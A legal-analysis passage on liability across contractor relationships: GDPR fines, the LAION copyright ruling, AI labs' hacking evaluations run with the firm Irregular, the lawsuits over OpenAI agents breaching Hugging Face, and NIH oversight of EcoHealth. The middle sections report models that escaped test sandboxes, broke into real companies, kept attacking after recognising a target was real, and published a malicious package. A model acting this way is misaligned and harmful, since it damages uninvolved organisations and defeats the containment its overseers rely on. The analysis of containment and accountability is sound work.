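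Courts have not yet settled how far control extends for companies that host other people's material. WNOZ's *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* reports that in late 2025 the CJEU held operators of online marketplaces responsible for personal data in their users' advertisements, and required them to check advertisements containing sensitive data before publication. By analogy, a website where anyone can upload training data might have to make the same checks. But Germany's Federal Court of Justice doubts whether the marketplace ruling applies to posts on Facebook, and has asked the CJEU how far Meta is responsible for them.

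### Fines for a contractor's processing

The Lithuanian government and the Council of the EU argued that each country could decide whether to fine controllers that were not at fault. The CJEU disagreed, holding that an authority can fine a controller under the GDPR only for intentional or negligent infringements.

A controller is at fault if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the GDPR. A regulator can meet this standard more easily than it could prove actual knowledge or satisfy the wilful blindness test in *Global-Tech*. A company can be at fault even if its managers neither took part nor knew, so a lab's directors gain little by leaving all contact with a data supplier to junior engineers. The ruling on fault concerned only fines. Authorities have other powers, including orders to change or stop the processing.

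If there is fault, an authority can fine the controller for processing that only its contractor carried out. The CJEU recognised three situations in which the controller is not responsible for the contractor's conduct:

- the contractor processed the data for its own purposes;
- it processed the data in a way that was incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements set by the controller;
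- it processed the data in such a way that one could not reasonably think the controller had consented.

The contractor then becomes a controller for that processing. A firm hired to record adult volunteers acts for its own purposes if it secretly keeps the recordings to train its own product. It goes outside the lab's arrangements if it adds recordings of children taken from social media when the contract allows only adults who have agreed. The lab would not be responsible for either act. But if the lab receives the children's recordings and trains on them, that is the lab's own processing, and the exceptions do not cover it.

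Under this test, detailed instructions are evidence that the lab decided how the processing would happen, so the lab will find it harder to deny being a controller. They also make it easier to show that the contractor disobeyed. *The CJEU rules on the liability of controllers*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises controllers to oversee their processors and give them clear instructions. The advice is sound for a lab that will probably be a controller anyway, since under a vague contract it would struggle to prove that the contractor had exceeded its role.

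Under the ruling, an authority can fine a controller only once the controller's fault is established, and in practice the authority will have to establish it. But under the GDPR, controllers must also be able to demonstrate that their processing is lawful, so a lab cannot just wait for the regulator to find the documents. The CJEU did not say who must prove that a contractor acted for its own purposes.

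### LAION and the photographer

The second case involves LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, founded in July 2021. Its LAION-5B dataset contains links to 5.85 billion images on the internet, each with a short description, and anyone can download it for free. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that large technology companies used one of LAION's datasets to train image generators.

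LAION started from an existing American list of image links and descriptions. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and put only the links and descriptions of the matching pairs into the new dataset. One of the downloaded images was a watermarked preview of a picture by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke sued over the copy that LAION made to check his picture, not over any model that a company later trained.

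The EU's two exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns) are in Directive 2019/790, which member states had to write into their own law. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right. Article 3 covers only research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums, which may copy works for scientific research even if the owner has objected.

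Article 2(1) defines a research organisation as a university, a research institute or another body whose main goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research. It must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. The definition excludes a body if a company with decisive influence over it can get preferential access to its results. According to the directive's preamble, such influence comes from a company's structural position, for example as a shareholder or member. The preamble also states that research organisations can keep the exemption when they partner with companies, and can use a company's tools for the mining.

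Germany put both the research exception and the exclusion into section 60d of its Copyright Act.

### What the Hamburg courts found

Kneschke argued that LAION worked closely with commercial AI companies, whose names are removed from the published ruling of Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2024). Kneschke relied on three facts about the first company. Its founder had said in an interview that the company financed the dataset, one of LAION's founders was head of machine-learning operations there, and another LAION member worked there as a research scientist.

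His evidence about a second company came from an online chat in September 2021. One of LAION's founders had urged colleagues to hurry because LAION had received $5,000 from an employee of a commercial AI company. The founder added that they should give this person the data even if they could not yet release it publicly.

LAION replied that the first company had supplied computing power while the association was being set up, but no money. Another body had done the same. The company had no preferential access, and neither it nor its legal representatives were members of LAION. The members who worked in the industry were volunteers and needed paid jobs.

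The court ruled for LAION on September 27, 2024. Creating the dataset counted as scientific research, even though it produced no findings by itself, because researchers could later use it to make findings. It also counted as non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away. The judges said that whether research is non-commercial depends on the nature of the research, regardless of how the organisation is financed. The members' paid jobs did not make their employers' activities LAION's own.

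The claim of decisive influence failed as well. The judges inferred from the wording of section 60d that Kneschke had to prove such influence. Two members' jobs at the first company did not show that it controlled LAION's research. Kneschke had not alleged that this company had preferential access, only that it had trained a product on the dataset. The offer in the chat might have amounted to preferential access for the second company, but the judges left that open because he had not shown that it had decisive influence. The exclusion requires the same company to have both decisive influence and preferential access. Even if everything Kneschke alleged was true, one company had some influence and the other had an offer of early access.

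The ruling on the burden of proof is open to doubt. German law states the exclusion as a separate rule, which suggests that the copyright owner must prove it. But the directive includes the same condition in its definition of a research organisation, and a body that relies on an exemption would ordinarily have to show that it qualifies. The burden matters because outsiders can rarely see who runs an association, and Kneschke's best evidence was a chat message from the association's founder.

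### The appeals

Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed the photographer's appeal on December 10, 2025. Its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), gives two grounds. LAION could use the research exception, and commercial companies' ability to use the dataset did not change this, because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. It could also use the general exception open to everyone, because the agency had not reserved its rights in a machine-readable form. (The regional court had left the general exception undecided, but had leaned towards accepting the agency's ordinary written terms.)

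The second ground makes the research test less important on these facts. Being a research body only makes a difference when the owner has validly opted out. If the reservation was ineffective, a profit-making company could have copied the photograph for the same analysis and won.

*The German LAION decision* (2024), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, criticised the first ruling for the way it moved from data mining to AI training. The appeal judges dealt with a similar objection by treating LAION's comparison of pictures and descriptions as data mining in itself. They therefore considered it irrelevant whether the later training of models was also data mining, according to the Federal Court of Justice's summary in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

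The Federal Court of Justice heard a further appeal on September 3, 2026. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one description was not data mining, which requires large quantities of data, as AFP reported in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said that the download was a copy, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it, and that his court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the CJEU. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as poised to refer questions, including some on the research exemption. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), a brief news item, gives December 17, 2026 as the decision date. If the court makes a referral, the CJEU may have to explain what decisive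 influence means, and the Hamburg rulings will then be a weaker guide.

### Influence with and without receipt

Imagine that a research body builds a public dataset of photographs of identifiable people, and that a company is involved in some way. The results under the two tests would probably be as follows:

| The company's part in the project | Is it a controller for the collection? | Does the research body lose its exemption? |
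|---|---|---|
| Gives money, with no say in the work and no early access | Probably not | No |
| Helps decide whose photographs to collect, for its own purposes, but never receives them | Yes | No |
| Has no say, but gets the dataset six months early | Probably not | No |
| Downloads the dataset after its public release | No | No |
| Controls the body's board, chooses the photographs for its own product and gets them six months early | Yes | Yes |

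A company does not fail either test merely by giving money. Payment may be evidence of influence, but the Lithuanian centre was a controller without having paid for the app, and LAION kept its exemption despite receiving computing power. Downloading a public dataset does not change who is responsible for creating it, although a company that downloads personal data becomes responsible for its own use of that data.

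The penalties fall on different parties. Under the GDPR, the authority can fine the company that influenced the collection. Under the copyright test, the research body loses its permission to copy and so infringes. Decisive influence and preferential access do not by themselves make the company behind it liable, so the copyright owner would have to bring a separate claim against the company. The copyright test also does not depend on what anyone knew, so a research body could lose the exemption even if it honestly believed its ties to the company were harmless.

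### Obtaining data through a charity

The objection behind Kneschke's case is that companies can use a charity to get data they could not lawfully collect themselves. A company can lend a non-profit its computers, employ some of its members, and wait for it to publish the dataset. The company doesn't need early access if few others have enough chips to train on billions of images. A rival with the same hardware gets the dataset too, but the company may not mind if the alternative is having no dataset.

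The appeal judges answered that open-source work is by nature available to everyone, including companies. If commercial use of the results ended the exemption, a research body could keep it only by restricting who reads its work, which would also harm academic researchers. Another answer is that the exemption covers only the research body's copies. LAION's dataset contains links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own legal basis to do so. Fabian Reinholz, a lawyer quoted by Law360 (2024), said the first Hamburg ruling was "not a general placet", or blanket approval, for training AI on copyrighted works.

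This second answer is persuasive for a dataset of links, though the company still benefits from the expensive work of matching and filtering the pictures. It would be much less persuasive for a finished model. Suppose a law banned training above a certain size but exempted non-profit research bodies on the terms of article 2(1). A company could donate the chips for a very large run, let the non-profit make every decision, and download the weights when the non-profit published them. The company would get the model without decisive influence, preferential access or any restricted act of its own. To prevent this, the law would have to limit donations of computing power for such runs or forbid the non-profit from publishing the weights.

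## Security tests run with an outside evaluator

AI labs test whether their models can break into computers, and they often hire outside firms to build the tests. The usual format is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into an invented company's machines and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Labs often switch off their classifiers (programs that block dangerous activity) for these tests to measure everything the model can do. Attacking an invented company is lawful, but the test becomes a restricted act if the model reaches the internet and enters a real company's systems without permission.

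In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google did this in environments built by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for leading labs. Each lab was the principal and Irregular its contractor. Ross had ordered the memos it copied, but none of these labs had asked anyone to attack a real company. The labs also supplied the models that caused the damage, so some of the conduct may have been their own rather than Irregular's.

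### The Irregular incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during an in-house test. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations in the course of six runs:

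- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company with the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
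- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic wrote the prompt and seems to have run the models itself, inside or connected to Irregular's environment. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access. It did have access, and Anthropic blames this on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Neither company says in its report what it had told the other. Anthropic may have asked for an isolated environment, Irregular may have promised one, or each may have assumed that the other had checked. Irregular also says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers.

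The other three labs' incidents were similar, but Irregular appears to have run the tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models were also told they had no internet access. One model attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave its model internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini guessed a password at one company and entered the systems of two more using credentials it had found in public repositories. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases.

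| Lab | Who appears to have run the model | Outside systems entered | When the lab found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Three organisations | July 24, from its own review | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Irregular | One website | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular | One company | Late July, from Irregular | August 5 |
| Google | Irregular | Three companies | Late July, from Irregular | September 18 |

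Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. By the time of its report, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular said it had made sure affected parties were notified. Google told the authorities and the three companies affected by its intrusions in May, but made no announcement until the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

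Irregular's account does not fully match Anthropic's. Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data, and says the public disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, and the difference matters in law because each company whose systems a model entered could have its own claim. Irregular also said it had waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented, although Google had not yet done so. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm declined on August 7 to say whether it had other affected clients.

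Other incidents that summer had different causes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave models internet access for a test that began on July 25. It found 19 events in which the models went beyond the permitted targets, including two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and sent phishing emails to real software developers. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) attributes an incident at the Chinese lab Moonshot AI to an overly permissive list of allowed connections. Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack either.

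### Unauthorised access

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Using a program to gain access is no defence. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that spread itself through the early internet and crashed many more machines than he expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter computers without permission. The law did not require him to have intended the damage.

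The labs and Irregular also directed programs to break into computers, but they expected those computers to be part of the test. On the ordinary reading of the statute, a person who attacks a machine honestly believing that its owner has agreed does not intend unauthorised access. British law is more explicit, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know at the time that the access is unauthorised. In the United States, prosecutors would still have to prove intent if they charged the lab with causing the offence under section 2(b) of title 18.

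A prosecutor could point to Opus 4.7's written reasoning, which identified the target as real before the attack ended. Courts normally attribute employees' knowledge to their company. A model is not an employee, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a court took the same view, the reasoning would be evidence of what the model did but would not show that anyone at Anthropic knew about it. No court has decided whether a model's apparent recognition of a fact can count as its developer's knowledge.

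After the July disclosures, a lab would find it harder to excuse the same mistake. If it ran a hacking test without checking the connection, a prosecutor could call that reckless, though recklessness falls short of intent. The case would be stronger if the lab's engineers strongly suspected that the connection was open and deliberately avoided checking, because a court might treat that as wilful blindness.

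Companies whose systems a model entered must prove the same intent if they sue under the CFAA, because the statute allows private claims only for violations. It also expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in August whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether police had contacted them. None of the four answered.

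### Negligence by the lab and the evaluator

To succeed in a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm for which the law allows compensation. The claimant does not have to prove intent.

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. An intrusion was unlikely in any one run. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's figure is six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But one check of the network before testing starts protects every run that follows. If the three organisations in Anthropic's report each spent $100,000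 on repairs, an invented figure, the total loss would be $300,000, far more than the cost of checking whether the machines could reach the internet.

Anthropic says either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by testing the internet connection beforehand, watching the runs as they happened, or reviewing the records more thoroughly. Irregular normally checks whether a fictional company's name matches a real one, but it missed the domain in this case. The labs can't easily call the danger unforeseeable, because it was the reason the tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

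Where Irregular ran the test, the lab would rely on the independent contractor rule and argue that the misconfiguration was Irregular's mistake. The rule does not protect a lab from its own carelessness, which could include choosing an evaluator without asking about its controls, or supplying a model without classifiers and without confirming that the environment was closed. Anthropic is more exposed because it wrote the prompt and seems to have run the models. Just as Ross was liable for its own copies of the memos, Anthropic could be liable for how it ran Claude, whatever Irregular did. A court could also hold both companies responsible for the same intrusion.

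Duty and harm are harder for the claimant to prove. Many American courts don't award negligence damages for financial loss alone, without injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove local residents away. A hacked company might argue that altered or stolen data is damaged property, but courts are divided on this. The owner of the affected domain could also recover less because, according to Irregular, the domain lacked common security practices, and most states reduce damages when claimants were careless themselves.

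### Exceptions for dangerous work

Using a model without classifiers to hack computers seems dangerous enough to make a lab liable for its evaluator's carelessness, even if the lab itself was careful. Attacking the wrong target is an inherent risk of this work, so the lab could not easily dismiss the misconfiguration as an unrelated mistake by the evaluator.

However, the exception for abnormally dangerous activities in section 427A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts is limited to "physical harm", as is the exception in section 413. Stolen passwords are not physical harm on any ordinary reading, but a model could cause physical harm by getting into a hospital's systems and shutting down equipment.

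The activity must also remain dangerous when people take reasonable care. That is doubtful for the Irregular incidents, because disconnecting the machines from the internet would have prevented them. It is easier to argue that the requirement is met when a model breaks out of its isolation, as OpenAI's agents did. No court has decided whether testing a hacking model is abnormally dangerous, or whether containing one is a non-delegable duty.

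### The contract between lab and evaluator

A lab and an evaluator can agree which of them builds the environment, checks the connection and pays if something goes wrong. Their contract can authorise attacks on their own machines but not on anyone else's. If the model enters another company's systems, that company is not bound by any clause that puts the blame on one of them. If the company wins damages from the lab, the contract may let the lab recover the money from the evaluator, though the lab can collect no more than the evaluator's assets and insurance will cover.

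A commentary in SC Media says that notification clauses usually cover only a customer's own engagement, so an evaluator that finds a faulty environment during one lab's test may have no contractual duty to warn another lab that used it. The commentary recommends a dated record of each run's network settings, a duty to report defects found in any customer's test, and a right to have old runs checked for a known fault. Irregular did warn OpenAI on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, but Google's intrusions in May show how long a shared fault can go unnoticed. A record of the network settings would also have helped establish who caused Anthropic's "misunderstanding".

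Bringing the evaluator inside the lab would make the lab responsible for more of the test environment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a lab's systems and staff much like that of employees, with access, security duties and legal protections agreed beforehand. The lab could then hardly claim that it had no control over the network. Testing inside the lab would not necessarily be safer, since the most serious break-in of the summer came from a test that a lab ran on its own premises.

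### The Hugging Face lawsuits

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and then compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run the evaluation internally, without its production classifiers. The models could install software only through an in-house tool, and they exploited a flaw in that tool to reach the internet. Because no outside evaluator was involved, OpenAI cannot blame a contractor's configuration.

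Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI and its parent foundation in San Francisco on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, which relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code. Among other things, that section forbids anyone to access a computer, or cause someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". The owner of a hacked computer can sue under it directly, but Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy, has not done so. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO that he decided it was important that "somebody do it" (*Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, reproduced by California Political Review, 2026).

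LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party challenge an unlawful business practice if it lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it lost dozens of hours of staff time to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can suffer such a loss by diverting staff to counter an unlawful practice. LASST's argument on this point is plausible, but OpenAI can answer that a group like LASST gives briefings on AI incidents anyway.

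LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026. Under this section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Defendants can also still argue that someone else was at fault, so a lab whose model escaped from an evaluator's environment could blame the evaluator's configuration.

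The dates in the complaint are LASST's best evidence of knowledge. The complaint alleges that the agents had reached the internet by May 26 and took control of the software tool on June 26. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the evaluations on July 7. By July 10, agents were using leaked credentials against Hugging Face. If OpenAI had learned by July 5 that its agents were reaching the internet, it resumed the evaluations despite a warning that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had received. That would be strong evidence of negligence or recklessness, but it might not show that OpenAI knew the agents would enter someone else's computers.

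LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or "through artificial intelligence agents that they develop, deploy, modify, or use". Because that wording includes agents OpenAI develops, it would cover an OpenAI model run by an outside evaluator if OpenAI knew about the unauthorised access. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

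California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on November 16, accusing OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's claim under the Unfair Competition Law alleges misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other parties' systems, and a second claim calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference that affects a community or many people.

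The nuisance claim concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models, so the state may not have to prove that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face. It would probably have to show that OpenAI knew about the hazard. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. A hazard created in a lab's private tests is quite different from one created by selling a product to millions of households, and no court has decided whether the same theory covers private tests.

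The complaint also covers many other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of those incidents public. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

The state seeks an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two named companies, which is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement to a user as a separate violation, but the injunction and the claim for profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI.

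OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The other labs' incidents support its first point, but they do not show that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. As of November, no court had ruled in either suit on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

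### Written transfer of duties in drug trials

American drug law has a rule for the kind of confusion that Anthropic and Irregular describe. A drug company that sponsors a clinical trial often hires a contract research organisation to run some or all of it. Under section 312.52 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the sponsor can transfer any of its regulatory duties to that firm, but only in writing. If it transfers only some of them, the document must describe each one, and any duty it doesn't describe stays with the sponsor. If it transfers all of them, a general statement is enough.

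The research firm then must follow the rules for each duty it has taken on, and the Food and Drug Administration can act against it as if it were the sponsor. Suppose a sponsor hires a firm to recruit patients and monitor the trial sites, but the contract does not mention reporting dangerous side effects. If a patient has a serious reaction and nobody reports it, the sponsor has breached the reporting duty, even if its managers thought the firm would send the report.

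No such rule governs model tests, so its use here is an analogy. Suppose a regulator had made labs responsible for four tasks in any hacking test. A lab then hires an evaluator under a contract that assigns it only the job of checking the target's name:

| Duty | Does the contract transfer it? | Who answers to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the target's name matches no real domain | Yes | Evaluator |
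| Confirm that the model cannot reach the internet | No | Lab |
| Monitor the runs and stop them if necessary | No | Lab |
| Notify outsiders whose systems the model enters | No | Lab |

If the contract did not assign the evaluator the job of checking the test environment for internet access, the lab would be responsible. The regulator could ask for the contract instead of having to reconstruct a misunderstanding between the two. The lab and the evaluator would also have a reason to discuss the connection before the test, because each would want to know what it was signing. A clause stating only that "the environment is isolated" might not be enough, because it does not assign the check to anyone.

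The drug rule works because the regulations around it already list a sponsor's duties. Without a similar list for model tests, there would be nothing to transfer. A lab with billions of dollars could also abuse the option to transfer everything by handing all four duties to a small evaluator that could not pay a large penalty. A rule for hacking tests could prevent this by, for example, making the lab keep the power to stop a run, whatever the contract said. Section 312.52 also does not decide who compensates an injured patient. Under a similar rule for hacking tests, a hacked company would still have to bring its own negligence claim.

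### The wording of company pauses

Labs have also announced pauses in their own work, usually in a sentence or two. Whether an outside firm could do the paused work depends on how the lab describes that work and who it promises will stop doing it.

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for "our most capable models". This wording does not limit the pause to OpenAI's own computers or staff. On a natural reading, OpenAI would break the pledge if it gave one of these models to Irregular for a hacking test, which is a form of evaluation, or rented a cloud provider's machines to continue training one.

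The answer is less clear for a new model. If OpenAI paid another lab to train one from scratch, it might not count as "our" model until OpenAI received it. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had trained nothing and that the pause did not cover other companies' models. Most readers would probably regard a commissioned run as OpenAI's training, since OpenAI would have ordered and paid for it, but the pledge does not mention commissioning.

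Anthropic reported that on July 23 it "stopped all cyber evaluations". The word "all" suggests that the stop included tests in partners' environments, especially since those were the tests that had gone wrong. Sending the same tests to a different evaluator the next day would have contradicted the statement, but Anthropic did not promise how long the stop would last. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The halt directly covers an outside firm's tests of Claude. It is less clear whether the pause covers training environments that a contractor runs on its own machines.

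Two days after Anthropic stopped its evaluations, AISI began the hacking test described earlier, apparently with Mythos 5 among the models. Anthropic did not necessarily break its word, since AISI is a government body that ran its own test, and Anthropic had not said it would withdraw its models from everyone who already had access. But many readers would have taken the stop to cover every hacking test of Claude. To cover this one, Anthropic would have had to say that it would not supply its models for such tests, and to ask outside testers to stop as well.

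A pause is not normally a contract with the public, so someone who dislikes how a lab carries it out usually cannot sue for breach. An attorney general could still argue that a pledge misled people if the lab secretly had a contractor continue the work. California already accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety. A court hearing such a case would ask what ordinary readers took the announcement to mean, so a narrow reading of "our most capable models" might not help the lab.

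## Paying for restricted research: US grants for virus work abroad

A research grant comes with conditions, and a recipient that breaks them can lose the money. The public can rarely enforce a lab's announced pause, because it gave the lab nothing in return. For more than a decade the United States has used grant conditions to restrict gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily.

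On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for new projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The pause applied only to federal money, so the experiments stayed legal and a laboratory with private funding could continue them. The White House only asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

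### EcoHealth's grant and the Wuhan subaward

EcoHealth Alliance was a non-profit in New York that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. In May 2014 NIAID, the infectious-disease institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave it a five-year grant to study the risk of new bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China through a subaward, an agreement under which a grantee pays another organisation to do part of the project. EcoHealth was therefore both NIH's contractor and the Wuhan institute's principal.

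The sums were small for such a prominent case. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, NIH's parent department, puts the grant at $3,748,715. It was one of three NIH awards to EcoHealth, which totalled about $8 million. EcoHealth passed $1.8 million of that to eight other organisations. The Wuhan institute received about $600,000, according to the SUFE Academic Newsletter's *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*.

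NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute and relied on EcoHealth to supervise it. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) explains that NIH's terms make the main recipient accountable for the whole project, including money that others spend. The terms also "flow down" to subrecipients. A grantee must do a substantive part of the research itself rather than merely pass funds along. EcoHealth might have argued under the independent contractor rule that it did not control experiments in Wuhan, but it gave up that argument when it accepted the grant.

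In May 2016 NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its work fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth planned to build chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses, to learn how MERS might have arisen in bats. It replied that the chimeric viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop work and report to NIAID if any of them grew much faster than expected. NIAID concluded that the pause did not apply. *Fauci's pardon isn't dated to 2014 by accident* (The Blaze, 2026) quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, as saying that the pause "most definitely covered" the research.

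NIAID made EcoHealth's offer a condition of the grant in November 2016. If a chimera's growth exceeded its parent strain's by more than "1 log" (tenfold), EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. NIH mistakenly left the condition out of the 2017 award notice. Under the 2018 version, EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately, and further work on the virus might need a review. The condition let NIAID fund the project without predicting every result, but it depended on EcoHealth finding out what happened in Wuhan and reporting it.

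### The late report and the missing notebooks

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due by September 30, 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 3, 2021. NIH's reviewers thought that one experiment in the report might have exceeded the growth limit, and found no sign that EcoHealth had notified NIAID. In November 2021, NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have them. It forwarded NIH's requests to Wuhan but reported no answer, and NIH terminated the subaward in August 2022.

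The inspector general's auditors criticised both organisations. NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on the growth condition and had failed to follow up the missing report for nearly two years. EcoHealth had procedures for checking subrecipients but did not always follow them, and it had charged the grants $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow. The auditors based their criticism of EcoHealth over the experiment on NIH's conclusion that EcoHealth should have reported that type of result immediately, and did not judge the science themselves.

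EcoHealth contested the two most serious points. It disputed that the report was late, because it had started the submission on NIH's website in July 2019, but the auditors found no evidence that it had finished uploading the report then. It also said that it had already described the experiment in its fourth-year report. NIH's experts concluded that the two reports more likely than not described different experiments, though the notebooks might have settled the question. If EcoHealth was right, NIH already had the result, and the work may have dated from the year when the award notice omitted the growth condition. HHS, however, treats the condition as having applied throughout.

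EcoHealth said it lacked the notebooks because the Wuhan institute had created and kept them. The auditors accepted that the institute had cooperated for several years and stopped after the Covid-19 outbreak. This answers a charge of concealment well, but a charge of breaking the grant's terms less well. Lauer (2021), an NIH official, wrote to EcoHealth that NIH's right to see records extended to subrecipients' records, and that grantees accept such terms when they draw the money. EcoHealth could have required copies of the notebooks while the institute was still cooperating.

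### Suspension and debarment

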